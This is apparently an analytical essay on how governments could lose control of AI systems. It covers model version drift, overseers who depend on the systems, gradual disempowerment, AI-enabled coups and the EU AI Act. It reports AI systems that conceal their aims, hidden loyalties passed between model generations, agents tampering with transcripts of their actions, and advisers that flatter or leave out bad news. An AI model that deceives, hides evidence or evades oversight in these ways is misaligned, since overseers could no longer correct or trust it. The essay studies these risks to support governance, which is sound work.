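The probability that all 24 versions keep the ministry's aims is 0.79 at *p* = 0.99 and only 0.29 at *p* = 0.95. With the old schedule of eight versions, the figures would have been 0.92 and 0.66. To be 95% sure that all 24 versions keep its aims, the ministry could tolerate about one bad version in 470. Nobody has measured *p* for a real supplier, but a risk that seems acceptable for one release may be unacceptable for a whole mandate because it accumulates with each version.

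Real versions are not independent, because engineers build each one partly from the data, code and outputs of earlier ones. In the extreme case, either all 24 versions keep the ministry's aims or none do. The chance that they all keep them is then 0.99 or 0.95, much higher than if they were independent, but any failure affects all 24. The average number of bad versions per mandate is the same in both cases, at 0.24 for *p* = 0.99 and 1.2 for *p* = 0.95. Chan and colleagues describe a more dangerous connection, in which a misaligned system "poisons" the development of its successors.

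A bigger problem with the calculation is that it leaves out correction. Officials may notice that a version has drifted and complain, and the supplier may fix it in the next release. Let *d* be the probability that a good version is followed by a bad one, and *k* the probability that a bad version is followed by a good one. If releases continue for long enough, the chance that the current version is good approaches

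*k* / (*d* + *k*)

The table gives the chance that the 24th version, the one in use when the ministry finally reviews the mandate, has the intended aims.

| Chance that the next release repairs a bad version (*k*) | If 1% of good versions are followed by a bad one | If 5% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 29% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

Even if the supplier repairs a bad version only half the time, the chance rises from 29% to 91%. The first calculation gave a much lower figure mostly because it assumed that mistakes are never fixed.

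Repairs don't change the chance that at least one of the 24 versions was bad for its two months in use, which is still 71% in the right-hand column. The ministry may or may not be able to undo what that version did. Testing before release reduces this risk. If tests catch nine out of ten bad versions and the ministry keeps the old version each time, each new version has only a 0.5% chance of being bad and still being released, and the chance of at least one bad version falls from 71% to 11%.

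The second premise therefore implies danger only if tests and repairs also fail. Both require someone to recognise that the system's aims have changed, which is difficult in politics. If a new version is less favourable to rural bus subsidies, its aims may have drifted, or it may have better figures on how few people ride the buses.

The ministry could also reopen the mandate whenever an update effectively changes it, as Caputo proposes for rules, instead of reviewing it on a fixed schedule. If examining a version takes three months, one team can examine 16 in four years, and the ministry can choose not to install the rest. Its system would always be a few months out of date, which hardly matters for bus subsidies, but the supplier may refuse to support old versions for long.

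Some limits work without any review. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as an example of institutions bringing a risky technology under control. A ceiling on the money that the budget system may move works the same way, and it applies to the 24th version as much as to the first. It doesn't prevent bad advice, because a system that can't move any money itself can still persuade the minister to move it.

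The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe offers less protection here than it did against the first premise. They argue that the speed of progress in AI methods isn't directly relevant to AI's impact, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. But the constraints they describe apply mostly when an organisation first adopts a technology. After the ministry has bought the system, trained its staff and connected the payment software, each update arrives through the same connection and deploys a new method without a new decision to adopt it.

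All of this could happen without self-improving AI, since suppliers already release software more often than governments review mandates. Recursive self-improvement would let AI change more between reviews. If progress became ten times as fast, as Chan and colleagues think possible, a four-year mandate would cover 40 years of progress at today's pace. They expect ordinary policymaking to fall behind, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI able to design its own successor is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

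In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer normal policymaking to emergency powers, but they concede that the United States isn't good at it. They blame veto points and procedures that have built up over decades, and note that the federal government has not acted even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and transparency rules. Their argument that institutions can keep control therefore implies, in part, that those institutions need repair first.

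### Overseers who need the system

The third premise is that the people who would test and repair the AI may not do so reliably. Officials who stop drafting budgets get worse at judging them, and experiments with reviewers suggest that some people follow wrong advice even when they could check it. The ministry may then buy another AI system to help its auditors, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight of AI by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

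Dependence by itself is normal, however. A hospital can't check its blood tests by eye, but it can send some samples to a second laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing part of people's jobs, so overseers might become more numerous and more skilled as AI spreads. They limit this forecast to AI that is far more advanced than today's but not "superintelligent", a concept they consider incoherent as usually described. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal, also points out this limit. This forecast therefore doesn't address the main worry of readers who think superintelligent AI is possible.

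The new profession would also have a training problem. The first supervisors of the budget system spent years writing budgets themselves. If a tenth of them leave each year and their replacements have only ever supervised, 35% of the staff will have written a budget unaided after ten years, and 12% after twenty. The ministry could have trainees draft a full budget by hand each year, much as airlines have pilots practise flying without the autopilot. But it would have to pay for thousands of hours of work that nobody uses, and might cut the exercise to save money.

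Overseers can stay independent if they use a different supplier's model and keep a few people who can work from the original records. The third premise is likely to hold wherever governments, to save money, let auditors rely on the system they are checking. Governments can avoid this until the last people who know the work have left.

### Why states needed their people

Even if the first three premises are true and a ministry's checks have become useless, citizens could still force it to restore them, as long as the government has to care what citizens want. The fourth premise casts doubt on that condition.

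Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this argument most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of which appeared as a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They give two reasons why large institutions serve people. People control them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, which keeps them roughly in line with human interests even where nobody votes.

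States have needed people in at least three ways. Taxes fund them, and most taxes come from people's work and spending, so states gain from a population that is healthy, educated and willing to pay. States also need labour, including the clerks and police who carry out orders and can refuse or strike. Finally, they need soldiers. In Petrograd in 1917, troops ordered to fire on crowds mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days.

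Automation could weaken the first of these. In an invented example, a government collects €100 billion a year, €80 billion of it from workers. If half of them stop working, revenue falls by up to 40%, and the government has to negotiate. Later, AI does most of the work, companies pay taxes on the profits, and workers contribute only €10 billion of the €100 billion. The same strike now reduces revenue by up to 5%, so workers still have the right to strike but have much less leverage when they do.

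The economy and culture could change in similar ways. A company needs fewer human workers and customers if its staff and business customers are AI systems. Culture has always had to keep people alive and able to work, since a community whose beliefs ruined its members would lose out to others. If machines did the work, such a community could still prosper economically, at least by the usual measures.

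Kulveit and colleagues think the greatest danger is that these changes reinforce one another. Suppose voters want a law that reserves certain jobs for people. The companies that profit from automation have grown richer and pay most of the taxes, so the government listens to them. They can also pay to shape public opinion, and people may already get much of their news, entertainment and companionship from AI. The law fails, the companies grow, and the next attempt is harder. People can use their influence in one domain to protect their influence in another only while they still control one of them.

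This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Each may do exactly what its owner asks, such as cutting costs, writing an advertisement or collecting a tax. Companies, officials and voters respond to ordinary incentives, and those who refuse to automate fall behind those who automate. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the loss of human oversight. They think the loss could become permanent and might lead to human extinction, and say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

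There is little direct evidence for the argument, because no state has yet automated away its need for people. The closest comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and are often less accountable to their citizens. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment* credited the paper with using such cases but wanted more of them, and more concrete scenarios. The comparison also offers some evidence against the argument, since Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions people build while they have leverage may survive after people lose it.

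Pensioners are another difficulty for the premise. Most no longer work or serve in an army, and in many countries the state pays them far more than it collects from them, yet politicians court them because they vote. But they live among relatives and future pensioners who still have economic leverage. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people in a country where hardly anyone had that leverage.

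### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but is unconvinced by much of this argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough, he argues that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that all humans losing power even with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

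His main economic objection is that people who lose their wages can still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can build more chips quickly. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. He admits that ownership is very unequal, so owning capital would protect humanity's overall share of wealth better than it would protect most individuals' shares.

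Defenders of the paper reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings today can earn more, but if her labour had no value, she would be left with nothing and would depend entirely on a government that no longer needed her. If they are right, the economic objection assumes that the state would keep protecting her property, which is part of the political question the objection was meant to help answer.

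The two sides also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people to remain the customers for whatever AI produces, and to copy those who flourish rather than those visibly harmed by addictive products. His critics answer that culture shapes what customers want. Both effects exist today, and neither side has measured which would be stronger.

Davidson asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power without noticing. Defenders of the argument answer that holding office does not guarantee control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has no say in how much. But British kings lost their powers partly through a civil war, an execution and an overthrow, so their history does little to show that rulers can lose control without noticing.

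This dispute matters less for oversight than it first appears. If a president and five executives keep control of AI while everyone else loses it, humans still literally oversee the AI, but the courts, journalists and voters who used to catch the government's mistakes are powerless. Davidson accepts that this could happen without a coup, as elites let markets and politics take their course.

### Advisers that could warn people

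Davidson's most interesting objection applies to all four premises. If AI systems were good enough to run a ministry and honest enough to trust, the minister could ask them what present plans would lead to, including whether anyone would be able to replace the systems in ten years. If the answer was no, they would tell her. Self-interest would be reason enough for her to act on the warning, because her own power would be at stake too.

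Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to aligned AI might be right. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, and better decisions could give people more of what they want. If so, a government that insisted on approving every decision would have less control over its future in the sense that matters. This argument partly resembles Sætra's defence of technocracy and has the same weakness, which is that it depends on people being able to tell whether the AI is as good as they think.

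The adviser must also be loyal to the right person or body. A system that a ministry requested to get budgets through parliament could serve that aim faithfully without mentioning that the ministry is losing its experts. Defenders of Kulveit's argument expect many government systems to be aligned with institutions in this way. An adviser that answered only to the president would avoid the problem but give the president great personal power. Davidson suggests giving every citizen an AI representative, which would spread the warnings more widely.

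The warnings would also have to be accurate. An adviser that is excellent at writing software could still be poor at predicting how a civil service will change over twenty years, so its warnings might be wrong even if they were honest.

Someone also has to act on warnings. Many governments have put off pension reform despite knowing for decades that their populations are ageing. Warnings are especially easy to ignore if other advisers are more agreeable. In the hypothetical government with 1,000 agents, the agents that left out bad news spread because departments liked them. Davidson describes something similar when he tries to make the best case for an argument he doubts. In his scenario, about 20 AI companies compete, people buy assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and those who want the truth are a shrinking minority.

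Competition could also make a minister ignore advice that she believes. Defenders of the paper imagine two rival groups that each ask their AI for as much power as possible, but only one insists that people stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it will probably be the one that gave up control. Critics question why only one should survive, since countries with different armies, taxes and laws exist side by side. The model therefore fits an arms race much better than decisions about a budget.

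Davidson thinks that even in an arms race, the leading states and companies are few enough to make agreements, with AI to help them negotiate. A warning from the adviser would then be useful only if each side believed the others would keep their word. The adviser can identify the problem, but trust or verification has to come from elsewhere.

A corrigible AI system accepts correction from people and doesn't try to prevent them from changing it or switching it off. In an exchange prompted by *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant argued that technical solutions are necessary but insufficient, because nobody knows what to do after they succeed. Another replied that corrigible AI would solve exactly this problem. Corrigibility would keep repairs possible and help to keep *k* high in the earlier calculation, but it wouldn't give the ministry a reason to make repairs, or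 staff who could tell that they were needed.

Davidson's remaining reason for optimism is that a gradual loss of oversight would give people years to study it and better AI to help them, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no chance to respond. This is a good reason to expect people to discover mistakes. It gives less reason to expect that they could act on them, if the fourth premise is right and their leverage shrinks over the same years.

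### What recursive self-improvement adds

The table separates the parts of the argument that need only ordinary progress in AI from those that require AI to speed up its own development.

| Premise | With ordinary progress | With recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Governments delegate more | Likely, at a pace that institutions mostly set | Stronger pressure from rivals, though institutions may still be slow |
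| Systems change faster than mandates are reviewed | Already true of much commercial software | Each version may differ far more from the last |
| Overseers depend on the system | Likely where ministries let their experts go | The supplier may lose its experts too |
| States need citizens less | Possible only after AI replaces much human labour, perhaps over decades | Could happen within years, before people adapt |

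Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI would be enough to bring about the outcome they describe, without an intelligence explosion. It could therefore happen even if the returns to AI research were too low for an explosion. Slower progress would give people longer to rebuild their institutions, but they might not do so.

Recursive self-improvement matters most to the third premise because the supplier's engineers could also lose their expertise, leaving the ministry with nobody to ask. Chan and colleagues also argue that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize or keep power, which connects self-improvement to the fourth premise.

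Faster research could also help the overseers. Chan and colleagues note that AI may speed up work on safety. They add that systems could become superhuman in a few fields long before they are superhuman in general, which would leave more time to respond. Davidson imagines millions of AI systems working on alignment while the slow loss of control is still under way. These systems might make each generation more trustworthy than the last, or they might be just misaligned enough to make little progress without anyone seeing why.

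Self-improvement could raise *d*, the chance in the earlier calculation that a version goes wrong, and lower *k*, the chance that the next version fixes the problem, or it could do the opposite. If *d* is 5% and *k* is 50%, the ministry has a good version 91% of the time in the long run. If both become 20%, that falls to 50%. A ministry that tests every version against the same set of past budgets, and records which faults the next release fixed, could estimate both numbers after a few years and see whether they were rising or falling.

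## Who would hold power, and whether control could be recovered

A finance ministry could learn from those records that its AI system was getting worse with each release and still not know who, if anyone, was benefiting. "Loss of human control" can mean three things. A small group of people may control the AI systems and use them to rule everyone else. The systems may pursue aims of their own. Or nobody may be in control, so that officials and companies all give instructions but none of them gets the result they intended.

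Nobody might be in control, because when one party loses control, another doesn't necessarily gain it. Chin and colleagues point out that several parties can lose control at once, for example when many companies rely on the same AI service and it fails.

### Whose instructions work

Suppose a ministry's AI system has cut rural bus subsidies for three years, even though parliament keeps voting to restore them. An observer could try to find out whose instructions, if anyone's, affect what the system does.

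| Situation | What the observer would see | A possible remedy | How the remedy could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people rule | The subsidies come back when one office asks for them, but not when anyone else does | Give more people access to the systems and authority over them | More people can misuse the systems |
| The systems pursue their own aims | The system accepts the instruction, but the cuts return in another form | Centralise control and make the systems more obedient | Whoever gives the orders gains power |
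| Nobody steers | Each office's instruction gets lost among the others, and the errors follow no pattern | Let one body decide | That body may keep the power for itself |

These signs may become clear only when it is late to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice a gradual loss of control until they have already ceded authority. AI systems can also hide the evidence. Chan and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

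Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems would seek power for themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists several works that describe such power-seeking as a serious danger. The usual argument is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek them.

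In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call the argument that AI systems would seek power credible but not established. One objection is that a moderate amount of power is enough for most goals. They answer that a system whose goal has no limits in time or space can always use more resources. Another objection is that a system may do better by working on its goal directly, but they think a system that can do many things at once could do that and seek power too.

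### An off switch and who holds it

Making AI systems more obedient reduces the danger that they will pursue their own aims, but it also makes them more useful to a would-be dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, though some methods could in principle avoid doing so. Chan and colleagues, who want controls on AI research, warn that badly designed ones could also be misused, letting a government slow down every company except its favourite.

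Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) proposes that people be able to shut down autonomous weapons remotely, using a switch that doesn't depend on the AI. Such a switch would give power to whoever holds it. If a country's parliament and election office also ran on AI agents, a president who could switch off all those agents could paralyse both institutions.

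The number of keys to the switch matters. In an invented example, a president, a chief justice and a speaker of parliament each hold one. Independently of the others, each has a 10% chance of failing to use their key in a real emergency and a 10% chance of wanting to misuse it.

| Keys needed | Chance that the switch fails in an emergency | Chance that someone can misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a single holder | 10% | 10% |
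| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three keys protects against both AI and people better than having a single holder does, so protecting against AI doesn't always mean less protection against people. But if the president holds one key and chose the other two holders for their loyalty, the arrangement is almost the same as having a single holder.

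### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* mainly argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove that need. A coup is a seizure of power from within the state, either by soldiers or by a leader who dismantles the checks on his own office. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

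A president who wants to spy illegally on his opponents needs officials to carry out the order. They can refuse, or question its legality and work slowly, as Davidson told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. Even a successful coup can fail later for lack of cooperation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he gives the example of Ghana, where a military regime handed power back after discontent spread through society. The officers couldn't run the country without other people, but they might have stayed in power if AI had been able to do those people's work.

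The report describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. One is through AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. A president could argue publicly that military AI should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might accept this without deciding what the systems should do if he gives an illegal order.

A system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or a ministry while secretly serving someone else. Self-improvement matters most here because, if AI systems build their successors, the head of an AI company could have one generation pass that loyalty to the next, and few employees would be left to notice. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a certain moment, but Forethought says such deception is still basic and easy to detect.

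The last is exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at political strategy, hacking or weapons design. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Their leaders could also keep the strongest systems for themselves, and might have good security reasons for not releasing them to the public.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than today's, and some of it assumes machines that can replace soldiers. The report uses invented scenarios and calls the risk "alarmingly high" without estimating a probability. Its argument about officials requires less new technology than its argument about armies, because a government could replace the clerks who process surveillance requests long before it could replace its infantry.

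### Would rivals, armies and courts resist?

Davidson argues on AXRP that a fraction of an army's AI systems could be enough for a coup. If 10% of the systems joined and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, nobody would stop it. Buying from five companies might limit a plotter at one of them to a fifth of the force, but the army would also have to decide what its systems should do when people disagree about who is in charge.

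Rival developers could also limit each other's power. Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI capabilities may preserve checks on power, and they cite a May 2026 finding that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. But if the leading company's progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company or country could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance.

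Armed forces are a serious obstacle to a secret plot. Davidson expects them to search for hidden loyalties because they already worry about foreign spies. A modern army would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and a company might find it impossible to keep secret control of them all. Someone could discover the plot years later by running a new test on an old model. These obstacles hardly affect a president who openly demands obedience.

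Courts could require military AI to put the law above the president's orders. Davidson thinks this would match the intention of the US constitution, but he isn't confident that the text requires it, because the framers didn't anticipate robot armies. Courts also rely on other people to enforce their rulings, and a president who controls the AI systems may have replaced some of those people.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested another obstacle to a coup. A company that could give its AI a hidden loyalty should worry that the AI already had hidden aims of its own, and that a coup would put the AI in power instead of the company. Davidson answered that the company might have good evidence that its AI was safe. But he agreed that plotters would have to spread their AI through the army faster than their rivals did, and that fear of misalignment could stop them.

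### Companies a state cannot do without

A company can gain power over a state without a coup if the state can't function without the company's systems. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Governments may buy differently, but they choose from mostly the same suppliers.

Suppose the finance ministry pays its supplier €10 million a year. A rival would charge the same, but switching would cost €24 million and take 18 months, so the ministry couldn't leave before the next budget however much it spent. Over a four-year contract, the supplier could raise its price by almost €6 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving. The supplier could also use this leverage to retire old versions early or keep auditors out.

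The state also has leverage, since it can tax, regulate or prosecute a company within its borders. A foreign government has much less leverage over that company. Davidson told Gultasli that the United States could come to control most of the strongest systems, in which case an ally's ministries would depend on the American government as well as on an American company.

Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He says this is because the weapons needed soldiers to operate them and no single company supplied everything. AI could weaken both protections.

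A supplier's leverage can also protect the public. Forethought wants contracts to limit what governments may do with AI, because a government can't change such terms by itself. But the leverage that lets a company refuse to help a president persecute his opponents would also help it resist a parliament that wanted to break it up. Buying from several suppliers makes the state less dependent on any of them, but it also lets the president choose the one that restricts him least. The contracts protect people best if all suppliers insist on similar terms.

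### Three harmful systems that governments stopped

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that the concentration of power through AI infrastructure will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established". Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Three governments have already had to undo harmful automation.

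In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for checking. The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the country's data protection authority later found unlawful. Officials made the final decisions and often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a small mistake.

Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, put the number of wrongly accused families at about 35,000. They add that the state took more than 2,000 children into care, though this figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused. The injustice lasted for much of the 2010s. A parliamentary committee condemned it in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

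Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread a welfare recipient's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and legally claimed benefits for the other six. The calculation would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so it could produce a debt she didn't owe.

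Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that the government used the scheme to pursue 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion, and that mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government abandoned the method in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

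In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. Nurses still questioned patients, but they no longer set the hours. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that in Arkansas and Idaho, which made a similar change, people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis lost 20–50% of their care overnight. They also write that even its creators couldn't fully explain the Arkansas algorithm, though patients' lawyers found specific faults, including an error in how it handled cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge stopped its use because the state hadn't properly notified the public of the change.

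None of these three systems improved itself in the recursive sense of helping to build its successor. Robodebt and the Arkansas algorithm applied rules that people had written. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the Dutch model "self-learning", but that would mean at most that it used earlier cases to adjust which claims it flagged, much as Wiener's checkers program adjusted its play. The three cases are therefore evidence of how governments recover from faulty automation, but not of how they would recover from AI that keeps changing.

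### Who would still be able to correct mistakes

Courts stopped the Arkansas algorithm, but they were slower or weaker in the other cases. The highest Dutch administrative court for benefit cases accepted the tax authority's harsh reading of the law until October 2019. In Australia, a tribunal member ruled against income averaging in 2017, but the government kept using the method and did not appeal. Courts would keep their formal authority if governments delegated more to AI. But the lawyers in the Arkansas case found the errors partly by questioning people who knew the algorithm, and an agency that had lost such people would have nobody who could answer those questions in court.

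Dutch journalists and members of parliament exposed the benefits scandal with the help of affected parents and people inside the tax authority. If AI did more of the authority's work, parents would still complain, but fewer insiders would be there to explain what had gone wrong. Forethought recommends designing AI systems to alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. An agency could have its system report unlawful debts in a similar way, but that wouldn't help if the agency's lawyers had wrongly told the system that the debts were legal.

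Elections did little to end these schemes directly. Australians re-elected their government in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running, and Dutch voters put the prime minister's party first again two months after his government resigned. But voting did help to bring out the truth in Australia, where the government that set up the Royal Commission in 2022 had just won power.

Staff who know the old procedure are probably the first protection that deeper delegation would remove. Some Australian compliance officers could see that the debts were wrong because they knew how to check them against payslips. Their superiors ignored their warnings, but that knowledge made it possible to return to the old method once the government gave in.

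Ramos and Stojmenova Duh point out that each case involved one system in one agency. A government that ran half its services on AI, as the United Arab Emirates plans to do, might have to repair dozens of agencies at once. The same judges, journalists and experienced officials would have to deal with all of them.

### What it costs to go back

A loss of control can be more or less reversible, depending on how long recovery would take and how much expense and harm it would involve, including harm done in the meantime. The loss is irreversible in practice if recovery would take longer than a country's people can wait or involve more expense and harm than the country can bear.

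The time needed to recover control includes the time to notice the problem, decide to act, and rebuild what the AI replaced. In the Robodebt case, the tribunal identified the legal fault within two years of the scheme's start, but the government took more than two and a half years after that to stop it. Better monitoring would have done little to shorten that delay, because the government already had the ruling.

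Rebuilding takes longer as experts leave. Suppose the finance ministry in the earlier example, which loses a tenth of its remaining budget writers each year, started with 100. If each expert can train two others in a year, the number of experts triples annually once retraining begins.

| Years since people stopped writing budgets | Experts left | Years needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 1 |
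| 20 | 12 | 2 |
| 30 | 4 | 3 |

The ministry can return to human decision-making fairly quickly as long as a few experts remain. After about 40 years the last of them will have retired, and it will have to learn from old files. It could find out how close it is to that point by switching the system off for a week each year and seeing what its staff can still do.

Control is much harder to recover when someone backed by force opposes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to Chile's 1973 military coup, which ended 46 years of democratic rule and was difficult to reverse. Still, General Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990, after his dictatorship had killed thousands of people. On the night of the vote, the head of the air force, a member of the ruling junta, publicly acknowledged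 the defeat before the government did.

If AI systems loyal only to Pinochet had run the air force, no commander could have broken with him in this way. This is the best argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, but it applies only if AI has replaced the people who might refuse. Forethought adds that AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals far into the future, so even his death might not end the regime. The regime would still depend on electricity, computer chips and spare parts. Its opponents might be able to cut these off, but the population would probably need some of the same supplies to survive.

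## Rules for how governments use AI

A ministry can keep the ability to work without an AI system more easily than it can rebuild that ability later. Most proposed rules for governments therefore apply while a system seems to be working well, when officials have the least reason to think about stopping it.

### What a mandate can say

The hypothetical budget system gained its powers one at a time, and no single extension looked important. A law can stop this by reserving certain decisions for people, such as refusing someone a benefit or setting how much one region's loss counts against gains elsewhere. The American and Chinese pledge on nuclear weapons reserves a decision in this way. But a person can make a reserved decision by signing whatever the system drafted. The ministry would be better protected if officials also had to write at least one of the minister's three budget options without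 the system.

Someone must also be able to stop the system. FedScoop recommends that, before using a system, agencies name officials with the power to override or suspend it. But such an official would be blamed for a needless suspension and get no credit for preventing a disaster. If declining performance triggered a review or a temporary shutdown at a set threshold, as Santoro suggests, the official would have to justify leaving the system on.

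A mandate can also expire, so that the system stops unless someone makes the case for continuing. But renewal can become routine. The US Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001, and kept extending them until three provisions lapsed in 2020. A ministry that can't write a budget without its AI system will renew the mandate whatever the review finds. The expiry date is a stronger check if the ministry must work for a week with the system switched off before renewing.

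### Registers, assessments and audits

People outside an agency can challenge an AI system only if they know it exists, so a public register lists the systems the agency uses and what they do. In an impact assessment, the agency writes down whom a system could harm and how the agency will prevent that harm. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) cites Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands among the governments that have begun to build such checks.

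Both documents describe a system at one moment, and the agency usually writes them. A register entry that reads "assists with the annual budget" stays true through 24 model versions. A prime minister's private use of a chatbot might never appear in either, because no agency approved it.

An independent auditor can check whether the description is true, for example by planting errors or comparing two versions on the same past budgets. The auditor needs a legal right to see the supplier's records and has to finish before the supplier retires the version being audited.

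### Keeping people who can do the work

A law could require the hypothetical ministry to employ 12 people who can write a budget unaided, and have them write one every year. At €80,000 each, they would cost just under €1 million a year, about a tenth of what the ministry pays its supplier. A legal minimum is useful mainly because a minister can't quietly cut it to save money.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, requires them only to take measures that support this "AI literacy", partly because the stricter duty burdened small firms. Neither version would protect the ministry's skills, because an official can know a great deal about language models and still be unable to draft a budget.

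### The EU's duty of human oversight

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to decide benefit claims or assist judges. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the oversight duty. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Suppliers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

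These duties apply for as long as the system is in use, so they cover later versions too. But a reviewer also needs enough time and a motive to object, and Article 14 mentions neither. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes responsibility for automation bias as unevenly divided between suppliers and users. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides how much time the reviewer has for each claim.

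The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Some AI systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The extra time applies to systems already in use when the duties begin, and it ends early if a system's design changes significantly. A supplier that releases a new version every two months would release 16 between December 2027 and August 2030, so the deadline for its system depends on whether any of those versions counts as a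 significant change.

### When a changed system counts as new

The Act has a similar test for systems that have already passed a conformity assessment, the check that they meet its requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which still shows the text from before the Omnibus. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A system may keep learning without a new assessment if its supplier described the changes in advance.

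The Act addresses systems that change after approval. But suppliers assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves, with no outside body involved, so they write the description that later determines which changes count as foreseen. CERRE, a think tank whose project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, says that how broadly to write this description is a strategic choice.

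One of its examples is a hiring system whose supplier switches to a newer general-purpose model, which significantly affects the accuracy of the system's predictions. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. In another, the employer changes the scoring weights in the settings menu, which may change who gets interviews even though the code and training data stay the same.

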